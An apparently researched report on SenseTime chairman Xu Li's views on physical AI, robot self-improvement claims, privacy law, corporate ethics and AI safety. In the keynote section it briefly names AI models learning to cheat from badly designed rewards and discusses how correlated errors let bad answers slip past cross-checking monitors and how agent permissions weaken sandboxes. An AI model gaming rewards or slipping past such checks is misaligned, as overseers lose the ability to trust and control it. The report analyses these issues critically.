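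Xu acknowledged that consistent pictures can still contain wrong physics, showing generated cars that passed through each other and one that drove over another's roof. A system that practises in such a world may learn tricks that work only there. Small errors also add up, so a robot that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps in a row only 37% of the time.

A deeper problem with Xu's argument is that a world model is built largely from recordings. A machine practising inside one may discover better actions, but it cannot discover where the model is wrong about friction or other drivers. Simulation is most useful for rare accidents, but these also have the fewest recordings. Real tests have to correct the model, which is why Wang wanted data from millions of cars. Zhang also noted doubts in the industry about how soon world models would be ready for mass-produced vehicles.

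Robotics researchers are trying the approach with world models that learn from real data. *Self-Improving Robot Policy with Compositional World Model*, by Yang, Lin and colleagues, describes RISE, a system that lets a robot practise in a learned model because real practice brings safety risks, hardware costs and constant resetting. RoboPapers' *RISE* adds that conventional simulators take a lot of engineering and still don't fully match reality.

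### Could language models manage without the physical stage?

Many researchers expect language models to keep improving without robots, through synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks them, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. In mathematics and coding, this produces new training data without new human text. Zhang's article on Wang cites DeepSeek's use of reinforcement learning as a way to get around the data shortage, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the next advance must come from the physical world.

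Progress on digital work in 2026 favours this rival view. *RSI 是一个好概念，但有些实话还是要说* (物理Ai社, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on these tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The column also reports AI researcher Yann LeCun's objection that code and mathematics are easy to check, whereas real-world experiments limit how fast such a loop can run.

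Xu's argument should hold best in robotics, but general models have done well there too. *RoboDojo* (2026) is a benchmark for robot manipulation with simulated and real tests. According to 雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆*, OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra scored 28.97 on the benchmark's agent ranking. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, which presents a specialised robot model, reports a score of 20.07 on RoboDojo, but also finds that performance kept rising with more robot data, as Xu's argument would predict.

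The company Xingyan (星衍智能) then connected GPT-6 Astra to Auriga, its software for measuring a scene, previewing movements and checking their results. 机器之心's *具身RSI的真假之争* (2026), whose text the company supplied, gives a score of 64.00 and a success rate of 57.74% over 6,300 simulated attempts. Auriga had no demonstrations of the test tasks and could not restart after a mistake. This is strong evidence that knowledge from text and images carries over to physical tasks. The result is also consistent with part of Xu's argument, because Auriga needed constant feedback from its surroundings and still failed in more than four of every ten attempts.

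### RoboRSI and recursive self-improvement

SenseTime entered this contest with RoboRSI, which the company described in its November update as enabling "recursive self-improvement in physical AI". In recursive self-improvement (RSI), a system gets better at improving itself. SenseTime released the full version, SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B, on 25 November 2026.

ITBear's *商汤机器人操作视觉语言模型正式版发布 仿真评测成绩提升* (2026) reports that the preview of SenseTime's robot system relied mainly on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The full version chooses when to use that model and when to write code to move the arm instead, for instance to line a part up with a hole and lower it in stages. It then adjusts its plan based on the result.

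| System | Reported RoboDojo score | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboRSI preview | 10.0 | ITBear |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 20.07 | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.97 | 雷峰网 |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B | 34.7 | ITBear |
| WorldScape R²SI, from Manifold AI | 46.58 | 雷峰网 |
| Auriga with GPT-6 Astra | 64.00 | 机器之心 |

The scores may come from different versions or sections of the benchmark, so the ranking is only a rough guide. Even so, they are evidence against reading SenseTime's claim to have surpassed the state of the art on "multiple benchmarks" as a claim to lead RoboDojo. More than tripling the preview's score is still a real advance for a fairly small model. DoNews' *商汤发布机器人视觉语言模型SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B正式版* (2026) says SenseTime released the model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which lets outsiders test it.

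The word "recursive" has less support. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) sets a strict standard. A robot must use its physical experience to make lasting changes to both the system that performs tasks and the procedure that improves that system, and these changes must make later rounds of improvement more effective. Few projects change the procedure, and fewer show that doing so speeds up later gains. Correcting a grasp after a failed attempt is useful adaptation but does not meet this standard, and neither does a higher score for a new release.

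Noematrix's *RoboRSI*, an unrelated project with the same name, provides more detailed evidence. It records each change its system makes to its own skills, and over ten rounds the number of simulated tasks the system had solved at least once rose from 32 to 83 out of 120. This is evidence of self-improvement, but it does not establish that the system became better at improving itself. After interviewing four robotics companies, not including SenseTime, 物理Ai社 likewise concluded that most results in the field so far are self-improvement and that the recursive part needs more proof.

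### What Xu means by AGI

In the 2025 keynote, Xu used "more general" AI mainly to mean one model that can handle many tasks, in contrast to the more than 10,000 specialised models on SenseTime's old city platform. This is the looser Chinese sense of the term. By that standard, general AI has already arrived, and the remaining task is to extend it into the physical world. When SenseTime launched its Wu Neng robotics platform, Xu called the combination of world models and embodied AI "a shift from tools to agents" (SenseTime). A search found no test Xu would use to judge whether AI had reached human level, and no date by which he expects it to.

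The only timelines come from Wang and concern robots. CnTechPost's *SenseTime co-founder predicts robot 'ChatGPT moment' still 2 years away* (March 2026) reported that Wang expected humanoid robots to need about two more years for a breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT, because they lacked data. Ace Robotics, the SenseTime-backed company he chairs, planned to have 10 million hours of data by 2027. *SenseTime Co-founder Calls for a Human-Centred Reset of Embodied AI* (zhangxinyue, 2026) reported that Wang had also acknowledged that truly general-purpose robots were years away.

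Xu's own recent remarks on physical AI concern much smaller steps. In September 2026 a SenseTime affiliate launched software for robot-run shops, and Xu said that intelligence in the physical world had to deal with real surroundings, actions and their results. He wanted teams that understood both the technology and the business to develop it in particular industries, starting with retail. 上海徐汇's *让机器人真正会开店做生意！商汤善惠发布零售物理操作系统SenseMart OS* (2026) reports more than 20 such shops, selling mostly drinks and snacks, with each worker looking after three to five.

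## Xu Li on regulation, ethics and safety, 2019 to 2026

In November 2019 a Chinese standards committee set up a working group of 27 organisations, led by SenseTime, to write national technical standards for face recognition. The US government had put the company on its Entity List a month earlier. SenseTime's sustainability report for 2025, *2025 年可持續發展報告* (2026), still lists the appointment among the company's milestones. A company that builds these systems knows how they fail, but it also has an interest in requirements that its products already meet. Technical standards mostly cover matters such as accuracy and whether photographs or masks can fool a system, and leave the question of who may scan whose face to the law.

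### Privacy and face recognition

Xu speaks most directly about privacy in his chairman's message in the same report. He calls customer privacy and information security the company's "lifeline" (生命線) and says SenseTime builds privacy protection into every stage of a product's life.

SenseTime's customer is often a city government, and the word "customer" leaves out the many people who walk past the cameras. The report's table of stakeholders has the same gap. It lists privacy and technology ethics as concerns of users, but the only concern it lists for communities and the public is charity work.

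Chinese law gives those passers-by some protection. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 classes face data as sensitive. A business that relies on consent must get it separately for this use, and cameras in public places must serve public security and have clear signs. Rules in force since June 2025 go further:

- An organisation may not make face recognition the only way to verify someone if another method would do the job.
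- It may not install the technology in private spaces such as hotel rooms, changing rooms and public toilets.
- It must assess the risks beforehand, and register with the authorities once it stores the faces of 100,000 people.

These rules constrain hotels, shops and housing estates more than the police, because public bodies carrying out their legal duties do not normally need consent. The 2025 rules also exempt research and algorithm training, although the 2021 law still applies to both. SenseTime's city business and its model development therefore face fewer limits than its commercial customers. A search found no comment by Xu on either set of rules.

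### The ethics committee

SenseTime set up its AI Ethics and Governance Committee in January 2020. According to SenseTime's *AI Ethics and Governance*, the internal members are senior managers from related departments. External members come from universities, technology companies or think tanks, and the board or two internal members must nominate them. The committee reviews products for problems with their algorithms, data and social impact. For a face recognition system, it might check whether the system makes more mistakes with some groups, where the training photographs came from and how the buyer plans to use it.

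SenseTime does not name the committee's members on that page or say how many products they have reviewed. A search found no public record of the committee refusing a project. Outsiders can read its handbooks and white papers but cannot learn from them whether the company has ever lost a sale because of the committee.

This falls short of a standard SenseTime set for itself. When SenseTime (2022) published a white paper on AI governance, Tian Feng, the head of its research institute, said companies should promote transparency "through technical verification". In the paper, SenseTime ranked AI systems on four levels: functional, reliable, controllable and trustworthy. An outside auditor would need test results and review records to place a SenseTime product on that scale.

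The company's principles also give the committee little ground for refusing a government. SenseTime's *Ethical and Responsible AI* promises "human-centric" and "controllable" technology, but it also commits the company to respecting and balancing countries' differences in history, culture and development. SenseTime answered the Xinjiang allegations partly by saying it complied with local law, which fits the commitment to respect national differences better than the promise of "human-centric" and "controllable" technology.

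Since December 2023, China has required companies doing AI research in sensitive areas to set up an ethics committee of at least seven people, including some from outside the company. Draft rules specific to AI, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also provide for a system of ethics standards. SenseTime had its committee almost four years before the requirement, and says it has helped draft more than 80 standards related to AI ethics.

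### SenseChat and the rules on generative AI

China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, the day after Xu demonstrated SenseChat. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no chatbot can guarantee. The final version, which took effect on 15 August, calls for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempts systems that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so SenseTime could develop SenseChat and test it with business clients before releasing it to the public.

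A provider that offers a service that is open to the public and could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator. In practice, officials also review the model before it opens to the public. The provider must use lawful training data, label generated images and video, and keep the output in line with "core socialist values". If the model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the fault by retraining the model or by other means, and report the matter.

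SenseChat opened to the public on 31 August in the first group of approved chatbots, alongside Baidu's Ernie Bot. SenseTime had launched its own governance platform, SenseTrust, the month before, according to the timeline in its *About Us*. So the company was preparing to sell tools for trustworthy AI while it waited for approval.

The detailed test came later, in a technical document of February 2024. Providers had to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of answers had to pass. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. The 31 risks include subversion, discrimination, breaches of privacy and commercial misconduct, but not a model escaping human control. Registration is also common. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality counts 137 registered large models in that city alone. SenseChat's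 approval is good evidence that it met China's content rules in 2023, but very weak evidence about more serious dangers.

A search found no remark by Xu on the 2023 rules. The closest is a general comment from July 2026, in CCTV Finance's *中国企业投身AI普惠徐立谈让所有人都能用上AI* (2026). Xu said technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and the rules on top of it decide what good products people build. He did not say whether he meant laws or a company's own rules. He also praised Chinese companies for cutting costs so far that AI would not be the privilege of a few.

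### The 2026 keynote

Xu set out his views on safety most fully on 17 July 2026, in a WAIC keynote called "Boundless innovation and bounded safeguards". A search found no full transcript. The best account is a Shanghai Observer report carried by NetEase, *商汤科技徐立：AI无界创新需有界守护，普惠在于增强而非替代* (2026). According to the report, Xu said AI was moving towards AGI and ASI (artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people). He said AI's development had no boundary, so the key was to build reasonable boundaries around its use.

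Xu's safeguards apply to products, data and the places where AI operates. Many proposals for controlling advanced AI would instead limit development itself, for instance by stopping work on a model once it shows a dangerous ability.

**Products that help people grow.** Xu said a good AI product should strengthen people without replacing them or making them dependent. A company could test this by taking the tool away and measuring what its users can do without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran such a test in 2024 with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Compared with students who never had a chatbot, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary one did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm, which supports Xu's view that design matters.

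Xu instead cited SenseTime's office assistant, Raccoon, which had passed 20 million users, three million of them weekly. He also cited a blind or partially sighted user who had made teaching materials entirely by voice, and a student whose AI-made short film had reached 150 million views. These examples show people making things they probably could not have made before, but they do not show what those people could do afterwards without the software. The principle also would not rule out misuse, since such tools can make fraudsters more capable as well as teachers.

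SenseTime, however, earns more when customers rely on it more, because it charges by the token. Xu proposed charging for each completed task instead. This would remove the incentive to produce long-winded output, but customers who could no longer do the task themselves would still come back and pay.

Xu wanted developers to keep data secure during a model's initial training and the later training that shapes its behaviour. This could mean keeping out illegal or harmful material, or stopping an attacker from planting examples that make the model misbehave. He also wanted several models to cross-check the results when people use the system.

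Cross-checking works well if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each checker misses one bad answer in ten. Three independent checkers would all miss only one in a thousand:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

But suppose 5% of bad answers fool every model because all the models learned from similar text. Then at least 5% get through no matter how many checkers the company adds, fifty times as many as if the models' errors were independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two models both got a question wrong on one test set, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Clean data also has a limit, because a model can learn to cheat from a badly designed reward even if every training document is harmless.

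**Physical limits.** Xu's last safeguard was to use sandboxes and restrict where robots work, then widen their use gradually. A sandbox is a computing environment in which a program can reach only the files and systems its operator allows. A robot can be confined in a similar way, for example to a shop with a fixed layout, while a person watches remotely. This limits the damage from ordinary mistakes and gives engineers time to find them.

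The approach is weaker against software agents, which are useful largely because they can reach email, payment systems and the web. Each permission opens a gap in the sandbox. At a 2026 conference, SenseTime product manager Lu Guoqiang argued for new infrastructure, which his company sells. He said powerful permissions and frequent vulnerabilities were exponentially raising the chance of losing control over the management of agents, Science and Technology Daily reported.

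SenseTime has also released RoboRSI for anyone to download and use, so it cannot enforce restrictions on which robots run the model or how closely people supervise them. In the accounts of the keynote, Xu does not say what evidence he would want before widening a robot's permitted settings.

In ITBear's account of the speech, *商汤徐立：无界创新拓展AI边界，有界守护引领普惠向善新征程*, Xu ends with a line from the *Daodejing* about the usefulness of what is absent and applies it to governance. The article reads like a machine-made paraphrase and gets at least one figure wrong, so the ending may not be in Xu's words.

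### Jobs

Xu said AI would "optimise" routine work that has a computer system at both ends, such as copying orders from one program into another, and he did not claim that it would spare every job. ITHome's *商汤科技董事长徐立：优秀的AI产品不应制造依赖，而是助力成长* (2026) reports him saying this would certainly happen, while 证券时报 reports that he said "may". He then cited a World Economic Forum forecast that 92 million jobs could disappear by 2030 while 170 million new ones appeared. In Eastmoney's *商汤科技徐立：AI真正走向大众不是替代人 而是放大每个人的能力* (2026), he calls this "only a very small slice" of the change to come.

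The figures are accurate but do not support his point well. They come from the Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, which drew on a survey of more than 1,000 employers and counted the effects of every major trend, including ageing populations, the green transition and slower growth. For AI and information processing alone, the report projected 11 million new jobs and 9 million lost, a net gain of 2 million, compared with 78 million in the totals Xu quoted. A net gain also does not show whether a clerk who loses a job can do one of the new ones.

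Some of SenseTime's products are in tension with the principle of not replacing people. In its sustainability report, the company advertises a digital presenter that hosts online shopping broadcasts around the clock with no operator, even when the human host goes home for the New Year holiday. This may add broadcasts that nobody would otherwise have made, but it can also let a retailer avoid hiring a second presenter.

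### Education as the way to spread AI

Xu wants to spread AI through schools because habits are hard to change once formed. In his televised New Year's speech, he compared adults to typists used to one keyboard, who resist a new layout that a beginner would explore. He said AI would become truly popular when children developed "native AI habits". SenseTime (2021) had already tied AI education to a principle it calls "AI Benefiting People".

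According to the transcript published by SenseTime, its programme has reached more than 3,200 Chinese schools and 400,000 teachers and pupils since 2017. In Saudi Arabia it has trained 2,200 teachers. Xu called education one of the company's core businesses there, so the programme is commercial as well as public-spirited.

Xu's examples were a teacher in Shanxi who turned pupils' essays into videos, and a 10-year-old who made a simple game in minutes. Both could make a child keener to learn, but dependence also begins with early habits, and China's 2023 rules require providers to guard against minors relying too much on generative AI. Xu said that pupils should learn the technology's limits, but he gave no results showing that they had. The figures count the people reached and don't measure what they learned.

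### The United Nations and Xi Jinping's speech

In the 2026 keynote, Xu said SenseTime was working with UN-related organisations to build the "AI Governance for Humanity Lab" and had helped write a UN report on global governance. UN ODET's *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia* (2026) describes the lab as a Spain-based initiative of the UN's digital technology office, supported by the Spanish government. The announcement does not mention SenseTime.

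Xu's claim is still plausible. The lab held workshops with industry in May and planned a report on how companies put AI governance into practice, and SenseTime could have contributed to it. SenseTime would then be one of many participants in a body that compares policies and has no power to inspect a company's models.

Xi Jinping, China's leader, spoke at the same conference on the day of Xu's keynote. Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026) quotes Xu as saying the speech had "deeply inspired" him and strengthened his confidence in spreading AI through openness and cooperation. Global Times is a Communist Party newspaper, and Chinese executives routinely praise the leader's speeches, so the quotation is weak evidence of Xu's private opinion.

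Xi made four main points in the speech, and Xu praised the ones about openness and international solidarity, which suit a company seeking customers abroad. In the published quotation, Xu left out Xi's call to keep AI always under human control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that the speech contained Xi's first known reference to "loss of control" (失控) as a risk specific to AI. She added that it was unclear whether Xi meant the dangers that concern AI safety researchers abroad.

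### Loss of control and safety commitments

A search found no statement by Xu on AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe. In his chairman's message he promises "safe, reliable and controllable" AI, but Arcesati notes that "controllable" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In the keynote, Xu named superintelligence as a destination, then discussed products, data and sandboxes.

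SenseTime was not among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Zhipu was the only signatory from mainland China. Signatories promised to publish a framework setting out which risks they would find intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing them. In December 2024 a Chinese industry alliance launched its own commitments, covering areas such as safety testing and data security, and 17 companies signed at first. A search did not establish whether SenseTime was one of them, and its ethics page does not mention either set of commitments.

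A search also found no frontier risk policy from SenseTime, and no published tests of whether its models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The latest items on SenseTime's news page are mostly about products, rankings and business results. SenseTime's models are not the most capable, which lowers the immediate risk. But the company releases some of them openly and is giving others longer tasks and control of robots, so the case for testing is getting stronger.

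The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which built InternLM with SenseTime, has gone much further than the company. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with the safety group Concordia AI. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross, for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. SenseTime could adopt a similar framework without waiting for new regulation.

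Other leading figures in Chinese AI have spoken openly about the risk of catastrophe. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He has more freedom to say so than the head of a listed company selling AI. But Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor on SenseTime's board, has also voiced concern. He chairs the corporate governance committee, which oversees the company's social and ethical policies. In March 2024 he and Zhang signed a statement in Beijing saying that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
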